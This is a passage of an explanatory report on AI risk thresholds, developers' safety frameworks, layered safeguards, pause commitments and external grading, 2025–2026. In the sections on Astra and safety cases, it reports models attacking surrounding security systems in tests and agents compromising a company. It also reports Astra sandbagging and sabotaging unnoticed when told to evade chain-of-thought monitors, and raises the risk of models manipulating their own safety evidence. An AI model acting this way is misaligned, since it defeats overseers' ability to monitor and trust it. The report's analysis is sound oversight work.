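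Providers may be tempted to move a threshold after seeing a model's score, and the chapter only partly prevents this. A provider must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release, but it can update the framework later. Nothing in the chapter expressly forbids a provider from moving tier 2 from 30 to 40 after seeing a score of 24. The provider would have to record how and why it made the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A change shortly before a launch would look suspicious, and the provider would need a reason other than the launch itself. The public might never learn of the change, because providers publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

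Fixing the criteria early also doesn't help if they are too lenient. The provider must justify them, but the chapter doesn't define an acceptable level of risk that the AI Office could check the justification against. The second draft's common scale would at least have let the AI Office see which companies had the loosest tiers. Under the final text, if two companies had identical models, one could set tier 2 at 30 networks and the other at 40. Only the first would have to hold its model back, unless the AI Office objected that the second company's limit was not appropriate.

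## What developers do when a model reaches a threshold, 2025 to 2026

The EU code lets developers write their own tiers and judge their own results, so what happens when a model reaches a threshold depends largely on company policy. The policies in force at four large developers are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Google DeepMind and Meta published their current versions in April 2026, and Meta announced its version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI's policy is the oldest of the four, but in May 2026 the company called it the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026).

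| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Misuse (including weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation), automated AI research, misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control |
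| What a crossing triggers | Stronger safeguards and a published risk analysis | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Assessment and mitigation, which start at an earlier "tracked" level in some areas | Mitigations, then a second rating |
| Test for the remaining risk | Benefits justify it | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it | The company determines that it is acceptable | "Moderate or lower" |
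| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body | The company, using its own teams' reports |
| When the assessment repeats | Every three to six months, and for much more capable models | During development and before each covered release | Throughout a model's life | For new models and new modes |

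### The thresholds and the tests

The thresholds still describe capabilities, but in more detail than in 2023. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the ability to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhD graduates could design and use a weapon as destructive as COVID-19, which it could not have done with the best models of 2023. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Both baselines are fixed, so other developers' releases don't raise them.

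Automated research has been harder to define, and Anthropic concedes that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase in a year. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that AI would not cross the threshold if it only kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed.

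The companies also differ in how they judge the risk that remains after mitigation. Meta rates a model without mitigations and again with them, much as OpenAI did in 2023. OpenAI now rates only capability, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

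Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously ruling out anything above "medium". This overstates the change, because the old limit applied only to the score after mitigation. But the new framework did remove a published score that outsiders could question. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, praised the framework's clearer structure but criticized its safeguards sections for setting no level of assurance.

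Anthropic asks whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. HSE also weighs costs against benefits, but only for risks below an upper limit, above which benefits normally can't justify them. Anthropic has no equivalent binding limit. It publishes a stricter standard as a recommendation to the whole industry, which calls for security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels for models that could help create novel weapons. In its own plan for such models, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more uses.

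All four developers leave the final decision to people inside the company. Anthropic has gone furthest in describing a role for outsiders. It requires an external review when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of its risk report omits information readers need to judge the conclusions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing the board, can also request a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic is working towards external review for models below that threshold.

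### The first crossings

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training with weapons. The safeguards include filters on dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and tighter security for the model's weights.

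Anthropic had changed two of its rules shortly before. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, saying that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into levels. Earlier in May, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely usable jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than theft by one of a few employees. That comparison of probabilities is fair, but a single insider who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

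OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level in biology. In July it treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High for the first time, also as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company now makes this judgement. OpenAI gives the model four sets of questions about laboratory work and compares its scores with those of human experts. Refusals earn no marks, which could understate what the model knows, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts them as correct.

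| Biology test, GPT-6 Astra | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment raises Astra above the threshold on the tacit knowledge test, so it now exceeds the thresholds on three of the four tests. OpenAI says two of those three tests may be close to useless for comparing models, because models now score so well on them. None of the four tests measures uplift, since no novices took part, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies with people might eventually change its conclusion. The large laboratory trial described earlier gives some reason to expect that, because its novices rarely finished the core tasks even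 with good models. Meanwhile, OpenAI is keeping the High safeguards in place.

OpenAI also tests for the Critical level in biology, at which a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. Astra scored below all four current thresholds. On a test of predicting how well viruses enter cells, it scored at most 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI set that threshold after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and describes it as preliminary.

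In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, offering it to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. That June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy is about cyberattacks, so a company can evidently restrict a model for a danger that its thresholds don't name, but it could also choose not to without breaching them.

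Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached a threshold in July. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that, before mitigation, Meta could not rule out "high risk" from the model in either the chemical and biological domain or cybersecurity. Meta added several layers of mitigation, rated the residual risk "moderate or lower" and released the model. It had approved the original Muse Spark in April on similar grounds. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that layered safeguards reduced that model's catastrophic risks to acceptable levels. When Meta added a mode in which several agents reason about a problem together, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* reassessed the model and left the risk levels unchanged.

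### Astra reaches the Critical level

The most serious case so far was in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as High in this area in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

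OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they gave Astra the official release, which it broke into after 12 more hours. Breaking into the operating system also took 12 hours.

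Irregular, a security laboratory that tested Astra independently, got less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges of Irregular's hardest type, which used real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could have relied on those findings. OpenAI gave more weight to its own experts. It declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released the model two days later.

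The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet satisfy its stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI had separately stopped some frontier training for two weeks after its agents compromised the company Hugging Face during a test. It held back a large training run for longer, until 28 August.

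Whether this amounted to the halt described in the framework is debatable. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped on 7 August until OpenAI had written the standard down. A defender could argue that OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and had stopped whatever its new controls did not cover. In September OpenAI said the safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from accessing the critical abilities, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, but it gave no pass mark for either requirement.

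In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra without other safeguards refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used attackers that adapt their approach over a conversation, and counted the model as safe only if it withstood every attempt. In another test, OpenAI gave the models the hardest tasks from an earlier hacking evaluation to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

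Six days after the release, OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

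OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not publish an estimate of the remaining probability of such harm, so outsiders cannot compare that probability with a limit.

### Why several layers protect less than they seem to

All these releases relied on layers of safeguards. At Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, the main ones are refusal training, filters, account checks, staged access, security for the weights, and monitoring for misuse or misbehaviour over longer periods. OpenAI uses a fast program to pick out messages about biology or hacking, then a slower model to assess them and block the worst. It also uses account checks to give verified researchers more help and to restrict help for suspicious users.

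Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if the failures are independent. If refusal training and a filter each stop 90% of attackers and fail independently, 1% of attackers get past both. The actual share is usually higher, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one safeguard is more likely than average to get past the next.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attackers are skilled and each have a 55% chance of getting past any one layer, while the other 900 each have a 5% chance. Each layer alone would still stop 90% of attackers, since an average of 55 skilled attackers and 45 others would get past it. With two layers, an average of 30.25 skilled attackers and 2.25 others would get past both, or about 33 in all.

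| Number of layers, each stopping 90% | Attackers who get through, by multiplication | Attackers who get through, with a skilled minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 33 |
| 3 | 1 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 9 |

The error grows with every layer. Multiplication understates the number of successful attackers by a factor of three at two layers and about 90 at four. In the stricter version of the previous worked example, safeguards had to stop 99.1% of the added risk, which is equivalent to letting through about nine attackers in 1,000. Three layers let through nearly twice that many, although multiplication suggests they meet the requirement easily. The true risk is probably higher, because the skilled attackers who get through are also the most able to do serious damage.

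A single event can also remove every layer. Suppose four independent layers let through one attacker in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that someone steals the weights and publishes them. The published copy has no filters, account checks or monitoring, and further training can undo its refusals. The expected share of attackers with full use of the model then rises from 0.01% to about 1%, and a fifth filter would barely change it.

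Developers can reduce the overlap by making the layers different from each other. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its filters for this reason. Some of its filters also analyze patterns in the model's internal activity instead of its text, so disguised wording alone may not get past them. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers for ASL-3, including a slower check after the answer is sent and a procedure for fixing newly found weaknesses.

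Two of Astra's layers of protection are not fully independent. OpenAI relies first on the model being well aligned and then on monitors that read its reasoning. A badly misaligned model would have a reason to hide that reasoning, so the second layer would be least reliable when the first had failed. The monitoring is also incomplete. It doesn't operate on one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, and on some requests through another it can raise an alert but can't automatically stop the conversation.

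Layered safeguards protect less when a company deliberately removes one, as OpenAI does for vetted defenders. The version it offers them, Daybreak Blue, completes 92% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 2.4% under the standard settings. Defenders need demonstration attacks to find out which flaws are urgent. Preventing misuse by these users then depends mostly on the account check, and OpenAI's list of threats includes criminals who take over a trusted account. Even Daybreak Blue fully completes only 3.5% of a wider set of arbitrary cyber requests.

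Testing layered safeguards reliably requires attacking all the layers together and counting the people who get past every one. Success rates for individual layers help identify the weak one, but they can't be used to calculate the overall rate.

### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Developers use a safety case to connect test results to a decision. Google DeepMind requires one before broad deployment, and an internal body has to approve it, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company terms. OpenAI calls its equivalent a Safeguards Report. Only a summary of the report for Astra is public, because the full version contains details that would help attackers.

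The argument for Astra runs roughly like this:

1. The claim is that releasing Astra does not leave too high a risk of severe cyber harm.
2. Severe harm could come about in two ways. Someone could misuse the model, or the model could act without permission.
3. For misuse, OpenAI describes the disasters it has in mind, such as an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, or a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.
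4. It then argues that ordinary users can't get the necessary help, that vetted users are who they say they are, and that thieves can't take the weights.
5. For unauthorised action, it argues that the model rarely attempts it and that monitors would catch and stop serious cases.
6. It supports each of these claims with tests, and company leaders decide whether the whole is convincing.

The structure makes the argument easier to attack. Critics can accept every refusal figure and still object that step 4 depends on account checks that OpenAI has tested less thoroughly in public. They can also dispute step 2 by proposing a third route to harm.

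How much confidence a refusal rate justifies depends partly on assumptions about how attackers work. In biology, for example, OpenAI worries less about a single dangerous answer slipping through because it thinks an attacker would need repeated help with problems at many stages. If so, blocking most answers and banning the account would be enough to defeat the attempt. If one answer could remove the main obstacle, the same refusal rate would justify much less confidence.

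A safety case can argue that the model is too weak to cause harm, that the safeguards are strong enough, or that the model would not try to cause harm. The first argument is the easiest, and Anthropic expects early cases about sabotage by AI to rely on it, but it is getting weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. When it is uncertain whether a model has crossed a threshold, writing the safety case before it is required is a good approach.

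Once AI systems do much of a company's research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic recommends that developers then examine whether a model could have manipulated that evidence.

### When a competitor goes first

If a company's policy lets it change its requirements when a rival releases a similar model, it can meet them without changing its own model or safeguards. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider doing this even for a model with "critical risk". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

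The public announcement is the most useful condition, because rivals and regulators could challenge it. The others depend on OpenAI's judgement of a competitor's product, and the condition that OpenAI remain more protective is easy to meet if the competitor has no safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

Anthropic also allows an argument from marginal risk, but with more procedural requirements. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Where the risk across the industry is high, Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. Comparing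 models only with competitors' tends to hide the rising total risk, and this acknowledgement would at least keep it visible.

Some companies tightened their rules in the same period. In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats and well-resourced groups without state backing (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). It also added the tracked levels, which trigger an assessment before a model becomes critical. Google DeepMind (2025) had already added explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable.

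### The promise to pause

In 2025 METR counted eight company policies that set conditions for halting development plans, including those of all four companies compared here. Meta set one of the plainest conditions. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, which it has since replaced, it said it would stop development if a model reached the critical level and nobody could mitigate the risk.

The best-known commitment was Anthropic's original promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts its history. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

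Version 3.0, in February 2026, made the promise depend on competitors. Anthropic now commits to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. For as long as it believes it has a significant lead, it must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must match their safety.

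Neither commitment would require Anthropic to wait if it were level with a rival that had weak safeguards, which is the situation in which the promise would matter most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it amended the text to clarify that it remains free to pause. But a company is always free to pause, whereas the old policy required Anthropic to do so under specified conditions.

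Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it.

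The blogger Zvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Employees, customers and legislators could treat the old commitment as evidence of how Anthropic would behave under pressure, but the company withdrew it before it was tested.

Anthropic's argument is stronger for research than for sales. A company that stops training may fall behind, but it can study a model without selling it to everyone, as Anthropic did when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic could have kept its promise about general release unconditional and made only its promise about development depend on what other developers did. But sales pay for research, and a company that gave them up for long might not remain at the frontier. OpenAI's interruptions in 2026 lasted only weeks, so they are little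 evidence of how much a long pause would harm a company.

The February rewrite was the largest of several changes that moved a limit or loosened a rule:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Lengthened the longest gap between full assessments from three months to six | Frequent deadlines left too little time for thorough tests |
| October 2024 | Dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer in computing power | Nobody could yet predict precisely how large the buffer should be |
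| March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define each safety level in advance | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | They added little to the risks in question |
| February 2026 | Made the promise to pause depend on competitors | One company's pause might make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | Let it share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff | Some details had become too sensitive |

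Several of these reasons are good. In 2024, Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days late because it was improving them, and a better test at six months may well be more useful than a hurried one at three. Anthropic also publishes and explains every change, which makes a list like this possible. But each revision came from the company the rule was supposed to restrain. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, so no one outside Anthropic has to agree before a limit changes.

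## How reviewers have graded the companies' frameworks

Nobody outside these companies can veto a change to a limit, but anyone can grade their published policies. SaferAI has graded them in the most detail. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in October 2025, using standards adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

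### The December 2025 scores

The graders used 65 criteria, which they took from the scheme of Campos and colleagues, whose two lead authors also worked on the grading. The criteria fall under four headings, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Identification:** how the company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and which measurements would show that a model is over the limit.
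- **Treatment:** its mitigations, and how it checks that they work.
- **Governance:** who decides, who can object, and what the public learns.

Each criterion had a checklist. To score well for describing a risk tolerance, for example, a framework had to state the most risk the company would accept in each area, perhaps measured in deaths for biological weapons and financial losses for cyberattacks. The possible scores were 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Frameworks scored higher for saying the company "will" do something than for saying it "may". One researcher graded the first three headings and another graded governance, then two more checked that they had treated the companies alike. The researchers published their reasons for every score, in over 100,000 words, so companies can dispute specific judgments.

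| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
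| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best practice combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

A hypothetical company that copied the best-scoring passage on each criterion from the graded frameworks would score only 54% (last row). The graders call their benchmark aspirational, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not mean that it does a third of what is feasible today.

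### Tolerance and proof

Reviewers gave the frameworks their lowest scores on the questions that matter most for an intolerable-risk threshold: how much risk the company will accept, and how it knows that its safeguards keep the risk below that level.

| What the framework should do | Best score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the tolerable risk, at least in words | Meta, 75% | Four companies below 25% |
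| State it as a probability and a severity | Meta, OpenAI and Magic, 10% | None higher |
| Set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse | 10% | None higher |
| Justify that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within the tolerance | Google DeepMind, 50% | Six at 10% or below |
| Show that security measures meet their target | Amazon, 50% | Eight at 10% or below |
| Show that safeguards against misuse meet their target | Six companies, 25% | All lower |
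| Show that measures against loss of control meet their target | OpenAI, 50% | Eleven at 10% or below |

OpenAI got its 10% for stating a tolerance because its definition of severe harm gives figures for deaths and economic damage. The graders objected that "it is unclear what probability of severe harm they would accept". Google DeepMind got 10% for describing its tolerance in words. It wrote that its critical capability levels correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". It declined to set a tolerance for misalignment, saying its levels for that risk were exploratory.

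Both objections are fair. A reader of either framework could not tell whether a 1% yearly chance of severe harm would stop a release. No company explained how it arrived at its risk tolerance. Nearly all the companies scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input, which British regulators have treated as central to the subject since the 1980s.

No framework set a measurable target for safeguards, such as the graders' example, "jailbreak success rate must be <1%". Amazon did best at showing that its security works, because it uses formal methods, which are mathematical checks on how a system behaves, for some of its measures. Nobody has an equivalent for a filter that must recognise every dangerous way of phrasing a question.

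A scoring scheme that rewards numbers, however, could let a company raise its score by publishing a numerical limit it cannot check, since risk estimates are still unreliable. The criterion on justifying the thresholds partly guards against this, but it is only one of 65.

### Missing methods or missing effort

Low scores could mean that companies have ignored good methods or that no good methods exist. Ziosi and colleagues offer a way to separate these cases. They went through the standard stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, reviewed the literature on each, and listed the problems that remain open and who is best placed to work on them. They graded no one and proposed no solutions. They sorted the problems into three classes:

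- Scientists or engineers have not reached a consensus.
- AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or challenges it.
- The right practice is agreed and compatible with established methods, but organisations apply it badly or not at all.

In their scheme, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it has any results, and applies them during evaluation, when it also decides whether to deploy. Mitigation follows and continues until the risk is acceptable, so an organisation without acceptance criteria cannot tell when mitigation is finished. They classify mitigation measures by whether each acts on the training data, the model, the system built around the model, or the wider world.

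The governance weaknesses SaferAI found are mostly failures to apply known practices. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors for decades, and AI companies could appoint them quickly. Yet only G42 had a dedicated risk committee of managers, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. A company that combined the best governance practices from all twelve frameworks would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%.

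In risk analysis, the problem looks more like a lack of methods. Even the combined best practice scores only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that mature practices may not exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise found no clear methods for defining acceptable risk, linking capabilities to it or choosing suitable mitigations. This excuses companies for lacking a well-founded number, but not for failing to explain how they chose their limits, since that explanation requires no new science.

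Clauses about competitors are probably the best example of a conflict with established practice. HSE does not raise its limit for a chemical plant when the plant next door is more dangerous. Yet Williams and colleagues count six companies whose frameworks consider risk relative to rivals' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Combining the two reviews requires caution. Ziosi and colleagues left out governance to keep their paper manageable, so they do not test SaferAI's strongest claim about application. The two papers also share an author, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI. Finally, a short list of open problems in an area may only mean that researchers understand the area too poorly to identify more.

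### Whether the grades have moved

Two companies rewrote their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and both lost points. xAI's February 2025 draft described what the company "would" do, but the August version mostly described what it "may" do. xAI also dropped a promise to have outside testers attack the safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research as speeding up progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In the next version, it compared the pace of progress with unspecified "historical rates" and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

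SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the December scores describe earlier policies, including the version of Anthropic's that still contained the promise to pause. The longer public series comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its reviewers give letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks, and convert the averages to a score on which an F is 0 and an A is 4. The table combines the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*.

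| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Framework, December 2025 | Framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | D− |
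| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | – | F |

The leaders' overall scores have barely changed in a year. The 2026 edition added indicators for military use and major incidents, so small changes in the overall score mean little. The framework grades are easier to compare over time because they are based on the same four headings throughout.

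Anthropic's rise is the surprising one because it came after the company made its promise to pause depend on competitors. One reviewer wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and credited its Responsible Scaling Officer and the external reviews of its risk reports. The panel also read Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which SaferAI had left out because it found the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive. The Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks and defines large-scale harm as more than 50 deaths in one incident or more than $1 billion in damage.

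Anthropic's one-step rise may also be noise. xAI last updated its framework in August 2025, before either grade was given, but its grade still fell from D+ to D. If a grade can move one step while the framework stays the same, a one-step rise is weak evidence of improvement. Alibaba Cloud gained a step without having published a framework, apparently because reviewers gave it credit for a dedicated safety team.

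Reviewers' criticisms have changed less between editions than their grades have. The Future of Life Institute reported, as in earlier editions, that thresholds are rarely quantitative. Its reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisers, that Meta does not disclose thresholds, and that xAI has given nobody defined authority to enforce its limits.

### How far to trust the grades

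The rankings depend on the weights. SaferAI weights its four headings equally, which is simple but has no deeper justification. Without governance, OpenAI would lead with an average of 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. G42's rank calls for particular caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. SaferAI discloses this, and G42's score is still low at 24%, but a framework written with SaferAI's advice is likely to cover what SaferAI looks for.

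Small differences in the totals also depend on judgement. If every criterion counted equally, raising a company's score on one criterion from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to its total, so three such changes would be enough to close the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind. Some of the scoring decisions are debatable. OpenAI and xAI both scored 50% on commitments to halt development, although OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at the Critical level and xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

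The Future of Life Institute's method has different weaknesses. Its seven experts weigh the evidence as they see fit, not all of them grade every area, and their individual grades are confidential. One of its indicators for information sharing is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The institute takes its four headings for frameworks from SaferAI and also draws on SaferAI's evidence, so agreement between the two reviewers' grades is not independent confirmation. Their grades can still differ. In December 2025 the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind the same C+ as Anthropic, while SaferAI put Google DeepMind 14 points behind Anthropic.

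A more basic limitation is that Stelling and colleagues grade only what a framework says. They check whether a company promises a process, but cannot tell whether the process is any good. A company could score well for a clear capability threshold that is set too high to catch anything. It might also ignore its own framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. Grok 4 also scored above limits for cyber tests that xAI had included in its draft framework but removed from the final version.

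The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Yet SaferAI found the most precise promises in security, with a combined best practice of 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse. The two studies cover different commitments, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a detailed promise as evidence of a working safeguard. Sixteen of the 65 top scores went to smaller companies outside the five that SaferAI considers the leaders. The graders suggest that these companies may face less pressure to carry out what they write, which may make it easier for them to promise a lot.

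A grade can also be too low, because a company may have stricter criteria than it publishes, either for security reasons or to avoid being held to them. Mistral got an F because it has no public framework. As a signatory of the EU code, it would have to give the AI Office an unredacted framework for any model the safety chapter covers, but the graders would not see it.

A risk tolerance that a company keeps private is of little use to outsiders. Suppose a developer has an internal limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, estimates a new model's risk at 1 in 2,000, and raises the limit to 1 in 1,000 to release it. The developer's published framework stays the same, and so does its grade. If the original limit had been public, the change would have been obvious.

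An auditor with access to the internal limit could catch the change without publishing it, and SaferAI's criteria give some credit for outside audits. In the frameworks SaferAI graded, G42 promised an outside audit every year. Anthropic promised one roughly every year but restricted it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The auditor could therefore have confirmed that Anthropic followed its procedure for changing a limit without checking whether the new limit was too high.

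## Thresholds in law and their enforcement, 2025 to 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. New York will have a similar law from 1 January 2027. Both states require developers to publish thresholds, but neither state sets those thresholds or can block a release. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but by early December 2026 it had only asked companies for information.

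### California and New York

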